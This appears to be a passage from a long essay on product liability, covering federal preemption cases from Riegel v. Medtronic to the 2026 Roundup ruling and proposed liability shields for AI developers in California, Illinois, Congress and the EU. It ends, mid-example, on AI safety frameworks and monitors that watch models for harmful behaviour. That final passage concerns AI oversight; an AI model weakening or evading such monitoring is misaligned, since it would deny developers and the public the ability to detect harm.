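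Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and most end in a settlement without a finding of fault, as Derek Lewis's did. But a company that expects discovery has to think about how a jury will interpret its emails.

### Preemption and the compliance defence

Most American product claims rest on state law, which gives way to federal law where the two conflict. A company can therefore argue that a federal statute preempts, or displaces, the claim. Preemption is express when a clause in the statute sets out which state rules it displaces. It can also be implied, for example where a company could not obey state and federal law at the same time. If the judge agrees that the claim is preempted, it ends without a decision on whether the product was dangerous. An early ruling may also spare the company from handing over its documents.

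A company that uses a compliance defence argues in court that it met the regulator's standard, and state law determines how much that counts. In most states, a jury can treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but may still find the company liable, on the view that regulations set a minimum. Texas presumes that a drug company is not liable for a warning that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, although the patient can rebut this, for instance by proving that the company withheld important information from the agency. Michigan treated FDA approval of a drug as conclusive, with narrow exceptions for fraud and bribery, until its legislators repealed the rule in 2023. A conclusive compliance defence protects a company almost as well as federal preemption does, but a state can repeal it without an act of Congress, which is needed to repeal a federal preemption clause.

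### The catheter that burst

In 1996 a doctor in New York used a balloon catheter to try to widen Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. The label warned against using the device in arteries as calcified as Riegel's, and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times to ten atmospheres, and it burst the fifth time. Riegel was put on life support and needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife, Donna, sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, alleging that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture were defective.

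In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law barred the main claims, so Medtronic did not need to argue at a trial that the doctor had ignored the label. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose any safety requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and granted approval only if it found a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.

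Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, held that the federal government had imposed requirements on this particular catheter, because Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as its approved application described and needed permission for any change that affected safety. He held that New York's negligence law also imposed a requirement, because a company that must pay damages for a design has broken a legal duty to design the product differently. New York's law would in effect require a different catheter from the one the FDA had approved, which the 1976 federal law did not allow. Eight of the nine justices agreed with the result.

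The ruling still allowed parallel claims, in which the state duty matches a federal one. Riegel could have recovered damages if Medtronic had departed from the approved specifications and the departure had caused the burst. Parallel claims can make a company liable for breaking the regulator's rules, but they do not help someone injured by a design the regulator approved.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, argued that Congress had never meant to take this remedy away. Congress passed the 1976 law after several devices had failed badly, the best known being the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive used by about 2.2 million American women. Investigators had linked it to 16 deaths by mid-1975. Congress knew that more than 500 women had sued, but Ginsburg found no sign that it wanted to stop such suits, and it created no compensation scheme to replace them. She thought the preemption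 clause was aimed at states such as California, which had set up their own systems for approving devices. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with her account of the history but voted with the majority because he thought the wording of the clause reached further than Congress had foreseen.

Scalia's reading of the statute was more natural, although Ginsburg better explained why Congress had passed it. Congress had regulated the industry more strictly because of its failures, and that regulation also gave it protection from lawsuits.

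### A lighter review and a weaker shield

Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had allowed a woman to sue the same company over a failed pacemaker. The FDA had let that pacemaker onto the market because it was "substantially equivalent" to a device sold before 1976. This type of review, known as 510(k) after a section of the law, compares a new device with an old one and does not formally assess whether either is safe. The Court said these reviews took about 20 hours on average. It treated them as exemptions from full review, so they imposed no federal safety requirement that could displace state law.

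The two cases make some sense together, because a company that submits its device to a thorough examination gets more protection than one that takes the shorter 510(k) route. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32, so about 99 per cent of that year's devices reached the market without the protection that Medtronic's catheter had. But the other 1 per cent included many of the devices that could do the most harm if they failed, such as new heart valves.

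### The same pill from two companies

The statute that governs prescription drugs has no clause like the one in *Riegel*, so drug companies have had to rely on implied preemption. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine. A clinician injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by a method that risked putting it into an artery. The drug entered an artery, causing gangrene, and surgeons amputated her right forearm. A jury found that Wyeth should have warned more strongly against that method.

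Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved its label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three. An FDA regulation allowed the maker of a brand-name drug to strengthen a warning before the agency approved the change, so Wyeth could have obeyed both state and federal law. The Court said Wyeth might have won if there were clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. It also stressed that a manufacturer is always responsible for its label, since it knows more about its drug than the agency does.

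Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court ruled five to four against patients who had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic versions of a stomach drug. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name drug. As Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson later explained in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a generic manufacturer that wanted a new warning would have had to ask the FDA to ask the brand-name manufacturer to add it. The patients' claim failed because state law required a better label, but federal law did not let the company change the label on its own.

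A patient who suffers a side effect that the label doesn't mention can sue the manufacturer for failing to warn if the drug was brand-name, but generally not if it was generic. Generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, and pharmacists often substitute them automatically, so the patient may have had no say. The majority in *Mensing* admitted that this distinction would make little sense to patients but said that only Congress or the FDA could change it. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic companies update their own warnings, which would have removed the basis for the ruling, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

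### Roundup's label

John Durnell used Roundup in Missouri for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Monsanto in 2019, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had not warned him about cancer. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted seven to two to reverse the decision upholding that award.

The federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Before a company can sell a pesticide, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must decide that its label carries every warning needed to protect health. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the company must then use that label until the EPA approves or orders a change, and may face civil or criminal penalties if it doesn't. The EPA had repeatedly found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer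 and had never required a warning. A Missouri verdict that required one therefore added to the federal requirements. Kavanaugh considered *Riegel* decisive because the medical device law has a nearly identical clause.

Durnell argued that his claim was parallel because Missouri law demanded the same thing as federal law, which bans the sale of "misbranded" pesticides, including those that lack a necessary warning. Kavanaugh answered that this comparison was much too general, because the clause would achieve nothing if states could enforce the broad duty to warn and ignore the EPA's decision about which warnings were necessary.

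Jackson, whom Justice Neil Gorsuch joined in dissent, relied on another part of the statute. Registration of a pesticide is only "prima facie evidence" that its label complies, meaning evidence that holds unless disproved, and it is no defence to a charge of misbranding. She argued that the EPA's approval could not be a binding requirement if the approved label might break the law. She cited a Roundup product whose label, approved by the EPA in 1999, did not mention leaks. The EPA then found that the product could leak onto people who followed the directions, and it fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide.

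The government's lawyer told the Court that the EPA does not penalise companies for keeping an approved label. The leak case suggests that it has done so at least once. Kavanaugh answered that even if the EPA tried to penalise them, a section headed "miscellaneous" about the agency's own enforcement could hardly cancel the preemption clause. That is a reasonable way to read a statute, but it is odd that the EPA can decide that its approval was mistaken and fine the company, while a jury that reaches the same conclusion cannot compensate the person who was hurt.

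The justices also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a warning without the EPA's permission. Jackson listed six letters in which the EPA had let manufacturers, including a subsidiary of Monsanto's owner, Bayer, add state-specific cancer warnings as "minor modifications". Kavanaugh thought the regulations required approval for any warning about a hazard. He added that the answer did not affect express preemption, since the EPA had not required the warning.

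The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. In its petition, Monsanto (2025) counted more than 100,000 plaintiffs with claims like Durnell's. The ruling soon had its first effects. In *Monsanto Company v. Daniel Anderson, et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside another Missouri judgment against the company and told the state court to reconsider it. Edwin Hardeman, who won $25 million over the same missing warning, benefited from reaching the Court earlier. It declined to hear Monsanto's appeal in his case in 2022, according to Capital Press' *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*.

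After these five cases, an injured person's rights depend heavily on which product caused the injury and how the regulator dealt with it:

| Product | Regulator's decision | Case | Claim over an approved design or label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Full premarket approval | *Riegel* (2008) | Only if the company broke a federal rule |
| Medical device | Clearance as equivalent to an older device | *Lohr* (1996) | Usually possible |
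| Brand-name drug | Approval, but the company may strengthen warnings | *Levine* (2009) | Usually possible over a missing warning |
| Generic drug | Approval with a copied label | *Mensing* (2011) | Mostly barred |
| Pesticide | Registration with an approved label | *Durnell* (2026) | Barred if the EPA has judged the warning unnecessary |

Other industries may benefit from the latest ruling because, as Kavanaugh noted, statutes on products from meat to cosmetics contain similar labelling clauses. Some legislators have also proposed protection for AI developers.

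### Why a jury might be the wrong judge

Scalia argued in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has saved. Suppose a new heart device saves 100 of every 1,000 patients who receive it and kills 5 who would otherwise have lived. The families of those 5 can sue. If juries awarded each family $4 million, the manufacturer would owe $20 million, or $20,000 for every patient treated. If hospitals will pay that much extra per device, the arrangement works like insurance. If they won't, the manufacturer may withdraw the device, in which case 95 more of every 1,000 patients will die. The law requires the FDA to weigh the 100 patients saved against the 5 killed.

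This is a good argument about device design, where making a device safer may make it less effective. But it assumes that juries blame the manufacturer for every death, when claimants must also prove that something was wrong with the product. The argument is weaker for warnings, since a sentence on a label does not stop anyone from buying the product. The pesticide industry responds that false warnings also do harm. Capital Press reported that CropLife America, the industry's trade association, told the Supreme Court in Hardeman's case that "crying wolf" could drive safe and valuable chemicals off the market.

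Companies also want one set of rules. Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the justices not to let "a single Missouri jury second-guess" the EPA, according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026). Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned of a "patchwork" of state requirements in *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Monsanto Co. v. Durnell U.S. Supreme Court*. A company that has to print one label for the whole country does have a problem if two juries disagree. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court Confirms that a Missouri Jury Cannot Override Federal Pesticide Labels* (2026) also argues from fairness, objecting to juries punishing businesses for "merely adhering" to federal law.

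Federal agencies have been less consistent than these arguments suggest about whether state juries should have a say. The FDA's chief counsel wrote in 1997 that approval and lawsuits each gave consumers a distinct layer of protection, but by 2008 the agency was supporting Medtronic. The EPA at first supported Monsanto against Hardeman, then the government changed sides after a change of president. By 2026, under another president, it was supporting Monsanto again. The scientific case for leaving labels to experts had not changed with each reversal.

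### What approval misses

Regulators depend on information from the companies they regulate. According to the National Law Review's *SCOTUS*, the EPA evaluates a wide range of studies that applicants submit under its testing guidelines. This arrangement is defensible, since taxpayers would otherwise have to pay for the tests, and the agency can demand more data. But an approval is only as reliable as the company's studies and the agency's ability to find their flaws.

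Some harms also take years to appear. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They reported in 2017 that 71 of them, almost a third, were later withdrawn, given a new warning of the most serious kind or made the subject of a public safety alert. Trials of a few thousand people probably couldn't have detected many of these problems, so the figure doesn't show that the FDA was careless, only that an approval is a judgement about the evidence available at the time.

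Kavanaugh replied that the pesticide law provides for new evidence. Manufacturers must report harmful effects, the EPA reviews each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition it to change a label and then challenge its answer in court. Court challenges can succeed. In 2022 a federal appeals court vacated part of the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate after finding that the evidence did not properly support its conclusion about cancer. The majority in *Durnell* cited that ruling briefly. The ruling did not prove the EPA wrong, since the agency had reached the same conclusion many times before 2020 and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union shared it. But it weakens the argument that juries are unfit to question the EPA's expert judgement.

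A successful petition changes the label for future customers but does not compensate past ones. Jackson wrote that the ruling left Durnell "without a remedy for the significant harms he has suffered". Congress has sometimes paired protection with compensation. In 1986, after lawsuits had driven several companies out of making childhood vaccines, it restricted claims against vaccine makers and created a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. The fund is financed by a tax on each dose and has since paid out about $5 billion. Vaccines are a special case, because society needs almost everyone to take them, but the scheme shows that Congress can protect manufacturers and still compensate injured people.

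### Evidence on innovation and safety

Scalia suggested that Congress had wanted to protect new devices from the tort law of 50 states. Stevens objected that nothing in the law's history showed that lawsuits had held devices back. "That is a policy argument advanced by the Court, not by Congress", he wrote. Bayer's chief executive, Bill Anderson, made a similar policy argument in 2026, saying that the *Durnell* ruling gave the clarity "necessary for innovators like us".

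Economists have found that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies with low or moderate liability costs did more research as those costs rose, presumably to make their products safer. Only very high costs reduced innovation. Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability raised research intensity by about 15 per cent for a company with average costs.

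Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found clearer harm in the market for permanent implants. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued the companies that had supplied the plastic, because the implant maker had gone bankrupt. Suppliers earned so little from each implant that even a small risk of an expensive lawsuit was not worth taking, so they refused to sell materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. Congress gave these suppliers special protection in 1998. In another study, however, Galasso and Luo found fewer medical device patents in states that limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors who worry less about being sued have less reason to buy technology that prevents mistakes.

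These studies make a stronger case for protecting companies with a peripheral role in a risky business than for protecting the main manufacturer, and they provide little evidence about pesticides. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority in *Durnell*, gave another reason for doubt in a separate opinion, where he said he thought the cost of registration kept smaller companies out of the pesticide market and the scheme benefited established ones. If he is right, a shield that comes with registration gives the most protection to established companies, which need the least encouragement to stay in the market.

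The evidence on safety is thinner. Diana Zuckerman and two colleagues examined the 113 device recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered most serious. Of these, 80 involved devices cleared by the lighter route and 21, about 19 per cent, involved fully approved devices, which had made up only 1 per cent of the devices that the FDA let onto the market in 2005. This is probably mainly because the FDA reserves full approval for dangerous types of device. The figures don't show whether companies became less careful after *Riegel*, which came in the middle of the period. But they are a reason not to treat full approval as a guarantee of safety, and most people injured by those 21 devices would have had difficulty suing over an approved design.

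### When the company and the agency point at each other

The argument over Roundup's label shows how approval can leave nobody answerable. Monsanto's *Reply Brief* (2026) said that the EPA had "exhaustively studied" glyphosate for 50 years and had approved hundreds of labels for it without a cancer warning. The company could therefore refer questions about the label to the EPA, which could in turn point to the studies manufacturers had submitted and their legal duty to report new dangers.

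Each could also explain why it had not acted. Monsanto said federal law prevented it from changing the label without permission. The Missouri appeals court pointed out that the company could have asked for permission and given its reasons, but according to FindLaw, it does not appear to have done so. Monsanto had no reason to ask, since it believed glyphosate was safe. But if a company believes its product is safe and the agency waits for a company to say it isn't, there will be a new warning only if somebody else petitions for one.

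The law required Monsanto to register Roundup, and the EPA first registered it in 1974, decades before these lawsuits, so none of this means that Monsanto sought approval to avoid blame. The protection resembles what Hood calls an agency strategy, but Congress and the courts created it.

The injured person may still be able to sue someone other than the manufacturer, such as the doctor or clinic that used the product. Preemption did not protect the doctor who overinflated Riegel's catheter, and the clinic that treated Levine settled with her before she took Wyeth to trial. A doctor who uses an approved device can therefore have more legal responsibility for an injury than the company that designed the device.

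The agency itself is very hard to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim damages from the United States government, but not for decisions in which officials exercise discretion about policy, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its dangers. The Supreme Court allowed a claim to go ahead in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), after a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that the regulator had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required, and officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. If the regulator had received all the data and misjudged it, the family would almost certainly have had no claim against the government.

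## Attempts to limit AI developers' liability, 2025–2026

In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, proposed a bill, SB 813, to give AI developers protection similar to what Medtronic got from the FDA's approval of its catheter. Private organisations would certify AI products, and a developer with a certificate could defeat most claims from people its product had injured. The bill became law on 9 September 2026 without that protection. Legislators in Illinois and Washington have proposed other limits on liability, while new European Union rules will soon make it easier to sue.

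### A certificate that could end a claim

Senator McNerney's proposed standards would be voluntary, but his office said that developers who met them would be "eligible for certain legal protections". The state's attorney general would choose the certifiers. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the defendant could use the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves everything they allege. The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield". The only exception would be for intentional misconduct.

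In *SB 813 (McNerney)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) called the bill's liability shield "near total immunity". The committee read the shield as covering the companies that deployed a certified product as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving application but sends its cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The certifier might lose its designation, but the bill provided no other penalty for certifying a dangerous product.

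The state would also have had little control over the certifiers. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one, could not have modified its plan for certifying products, and would have learned about its independence from the certifier's annual audit of itself. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the necessary expertise. Fathom therefore stood to gain from the bill, though it may also have believed that certification would make AI safer.

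### Who wanted the shield

AI companies' trade associations opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were undefined and that the certifiers would exclude people from the industry. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the state to use established standards bodies instead. The registered supporters in April 2025 were Fathom and 21 individuals. A group of academics and other experts argued that AI was changing too fast for traditional agencies, and that legal clarity would encourage people to adopt it.

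The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent claimants, objected to the shield itself. They pointed out that a developer could already tell a court that it had met a good safety standard, and the court could decide whether that was reasonable care. They saw no reason for injured people to lose their rights if the standard was inadequate. A coalition of advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. The developer would be protected even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw its certificate.

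McNerney gave way in stages:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit on an injury claim |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | None stated |
| July 2026 amendments and final law | Counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome the May presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption protected developers much less than the original defence, because claimants in negligence cases already have to produce evidence of carelessness.

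CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the successive versions, shows that McNerney removed the presumption when he rewrote the bill. TechNet had opposed the bill when it offered immunity, and it opposed the new version too. One of its objections, quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), was that it "lacks clear incentives" for developers.

The claimants' lawyers and the advocacy coalition seem to have been satisfied, since neither is among the registered opponents listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 1 July. The committee's amendments added the final rule on how courts should treat an audit, which the analysis attributes to feedback from unnamed stakeholders. The Assembly passed the bill on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's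 *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day with no votes against.

### What California enacted

The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Failure to comply with a standard does not by itself establish liability.

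This is close to the compliance defence that most states already allow, and it resembles what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do. SB 813 therefore gives developers little that is new.

The law is less clear about which audits count. An earlier version would have set up a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems. Legislators dropped the commission, and the agency must instead consult working groups about which standards to use. The law defines an audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, an auditor could confirm that a developer reviews complaints every week but not test whether its product is dangerous, so a jury would need to know what the auditor had examined.

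The agency must state publicly that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. A developer will therefore find it hard to argue that California approved its product, whereas Monsanto could argue that the EPA had approved Roundup's label. The disclaimer may also protect the state from blame if a system later fails, since officials can say they never vouched for it.

The audited company may pay its auditor "at reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. The Judiciary Committee had warned in 2025 that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive, but an auditor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the client. The agency will be able to suspend or terminate an auditor's designation over conflicts of interest. CIO Dive reports that a companion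 law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further in its June 2026 policy framework, which proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer for money.

### One injury under two versions

An invented case shows how much the changes matter. A pharmacy chain uses an AI application that warns pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations. An outside organisation checks the application in March and is satisfied. In June two of the developer's engineers report that it misses some combinations when a drug is listed under its brand name, and a manager postpones the fix until January. In October the application misses one of these combinations, and a customer suffers serious internal bleeding. She sues the developer.

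For negligence, she must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury, as the California Legislature's *AB 316* explains. The organisation's check would then have very different effects under the original bill and the final law:

| | Bill of March 2025 | Law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What she must prove | Intentional misconduct, if the developer had a certificate | Duty, breach, causation and harm |
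| What the developer may plead | The certificate, as a complete defence | The audit, as evidence that it took care |
| Evidence likely to come out | The certificate and documents bearing on intent | The engineers' report, the manager's reply, test results and the audit |

Under the original bill, the engineers' report would probably not have saved her claim. Postponing a fix looks careless, perhaps reckless, but it is hard to show that the manager intended anyone to be hurt. The developer could have used the certificate to ask a judge to end the case, possibly before her lawyers had seen the report. The pharmacy chain could have relied on the certificate too. Under the May 2025 version, the presumption protected only the developer, and the report would probably have been enough to overcome it.

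Under the law as passed, the developer can tell the jury about the March audit, and she can reply that the manager ignored a warning in June. If the auditor had reported the problem with brand names, the audit would help her instead. Like the minutes of SAGE, a document that a company obtained to protect itself can become evidence against it.

According to the law firm Baker Botts, another California law has, since 1 January 2026, prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the system. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* rules out the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A defendant in California therefore could not rely on a claim like Boris Johnson's complaint about a "mutant algorithm". The developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the error, or that the pharmacist should have noticed it. A jury might partly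 accept the second argument and divide responsibility between them.

### Certainty for developers

The main argument for limiting liability is that developers need to know in advance what the law requires. A jury decides whether a developer took reasonable care only after somebody has been hurt, and AI is so new that few settled practices exist for comparison. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the 2025 bill for offering a "predictable framework", but urged caution about who would do the certifying. Fathom argued that expert bodies could keep standards up to date as the technology changed. A developer that knows the standard can budget for it, and may release a useful product it would otherwise consider too risky.

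The Judiciary Committee replied that a shield would leave developers with little reason to do more than the standard required. If a fix costs $2 million and would prevent injuries for which courts would award $5 million, a developer that has to pay the damages saves $3 million by making the fix. An immune developer saves $2 million by not making it, unless its customers or its certifier object. A good certifier would object if it knew about the problem, but in the pharmacy case only the developer knew, because the engineers found the fault after the check. The committee also noted that a company deploying a certified product would have a reason not to examine it closely, since ignorance would make intentional misconduct harder to prove.

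Developers have a good case for clear standards, but a weaker one for immunity when they have ignored a known fault. A court can take account of a published standard and still hear evidence that the developer had been warned. The argument for limiting liability is stronger when a single accident could lead to claims large enough to bankrupt the company. In Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's study of manufacturers, liability costs reduced innovation only when they were very high.

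### Illinois and the largest disasters

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham's bill, SB 3444, would have limited AI developers' liability only for "critical harms", which Fortune (2026) described as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These included disasters in which AI helped somebody make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have exempted a developer from liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

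The protection applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. The developers best able to pay damages would therefore have been among those it protected. A developer whose carelessness seriously injured 99 people could have faced claims from all of them, but one that injured 100 might have owed nothing to any of them.

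The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a precedent for limiting liability for disasters. Congress capped the liability of nuclear power companies because insurers would not cover the largest possible accidents. But the act also ensured that money would be available for victims, and reactor owners must now buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. SB 3444 mainly required developers to publish documents, which would not provide money for victims.

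Fortune reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The rival companies each had commercial reasons to look more responsible than the other, but Anthropic was arguing against a protection it could have used itself.

SB 3444 stalled and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 under a rule for bills that miss a deadline, according to Illinois General Assembly records. That month the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which both companies supported. It requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that SB 315 contains no private right of action, so an injured person could not sue a developer simply for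 breaking its rules. Unlike SB 3444's shield, this does not by itself stop the person from bringing an ordinary negligence claim.

### Moving responsibility to professionals

In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed another kind of immunity in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which concerned AI used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Developers would be immune from claims over errors in a product these professionals used if they had published its design specifications and explained its known limitations and failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct. The bill went to a committee and had not reached a vote by the end of 2025.

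Lummis's approach has some logic, since a doctor knows the patient, can question the AI's suggestion and is already liable for malpractice. The publication requirement would also give doctors better information than many developers now provide. But suppose an AI system overlooks one tumour in every 200 scans, and its documentation says so. A radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year would have to find about 50 overlooked tumours without knowing which scans contain them. If the radiologist misses one, the patient can sue the radiologist but not the developer, even if the developer's carelessness caused the error rate. This would make the radiologist what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The published warning could also be used to argue that the radiologist should have known.

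### Displacing state rules without barring claims

Congress and the president have also tried to override state AI laws, but this would not necessarily make developers immune from injured people's claims. If Congress overrode a state law requiring developers to publish safety plans, the pharmacy's customer could still sue for negligence.

The first attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The ban exempted general laws that treated AI the same way as comparable systems, which would probably have preserved most negligence claims. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the bill.

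On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered onerous, and called on Congress to pass a national framework that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not give developers a defence against injury claims.

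In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly committee, it would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year and allow a federal centre to refer problems to the attorney general. Such audits could eventually affect injury claims. The Supreme Court treated a damages award as a state "requirement" in *Riegel*, so a federal law that combined thorough reviews with a ban on additional state requirements might bar many claims without mentioning them. Congress could prevent this by including a sentence that preserves the right to sue for damages.

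The state bill SB 3444 would have stopped applying if the federal government had enacted overlapping rules for developers of the largest models (BillTrack50, 2026). Other states are creating systems of private auditors. Virginia enacted a law in April 2026 to license them (LegiList, *HB 797*, 2026), and TechNet cited proposals in Ohio and Connecticut when it complained to the Assembly committee about a "growing patchwork". The complaint is reasonable for audits, since a developer might have to satisfy several auditors with different standards, but it does not justify taking away the right to compensation from a person injured by a careless developer.

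### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union has instead expanded developers' liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

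The directive also helps claimants who cannot see inside the product. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

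The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and the technology is so complex that proving them would still be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the pharmacy case, a European developer that refused a court order to produce its engineers' report would make the customer's claim easier to prove.

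Manufacturers can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, a much narrower defence than the one McNerney first proposed. For example, if a law required the pharmacy application to use only an official list of dangerous combinations, and the list omitted the one that injured the customer, the developer could argue that the law had caused the defect. It could not use this defence merely because its product had passed a safety check. A separate defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict it. Neither defence would protect a developer whose engineers had found the fault and were not legally required to leave it in place.

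The Product Liability Directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim for death, injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some loss of property or data. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on a defendant's fault, including claims for other kinds of harm. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person who loses a job offer because of a faulty AI screening tool will usually have to rely on other laws, since the Product Liability Directive does not cover lost income alone.

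## Vague commitments and shared sign-off in AI release decisions

A court deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care may want to know what the developer had promised to do. The largest developers publish such promises in safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond if a model can cause them. But a reviewer can show that a company broke a promise only if the wording makes clear what would break it. Michael Howard benefited from loose wording in 1995, when the home secretary was "not normally" to become involved in running prisons, which left him free to do so when he chose.

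### Why legislators write broad laws

In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982), the American political scientist Morris Fiorina explained why legislators might prefer broad wording. They can regulate an industry by writing specific rules for courts to enforce, or by giving an agency a general instruction and letting it work out the rules. Fiorina argued that the second option shifts responsibility, because people hurt by a rule will tend to blame the agency that wrote it. The legislators also lose some credit for the rule's benefits, so delegating helps them only if they shed more blame than credit.

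Suppose a detailed clean-air law would bring a legislator 10 units of credit and 12 of blame, a net loss of 2. If giving an agency a broad instruction instead would halve the credit but remove three-quarters of the blame, the legislator would get 5 units of credit and 3 of blame, a net gain of 2.

Legislators also write broad laws because they lack expertise or cannot agree on the details, so Fiorina's argument identifies an incentive but does not prove that anyone acted on it. An AI developer that writes a broad safety commitment has no agency to blame, but it gets a similar benefit by deciding later what the commitment required.

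### One promise in two versions

Developers often use a second AI system, called a monitor, to watch a model for signs of harmful behaviour. An invented developer could promise to keep its models easy to monitor in either of these ways:

- "We will not release a model if our ability to monitor it has fallen too far."
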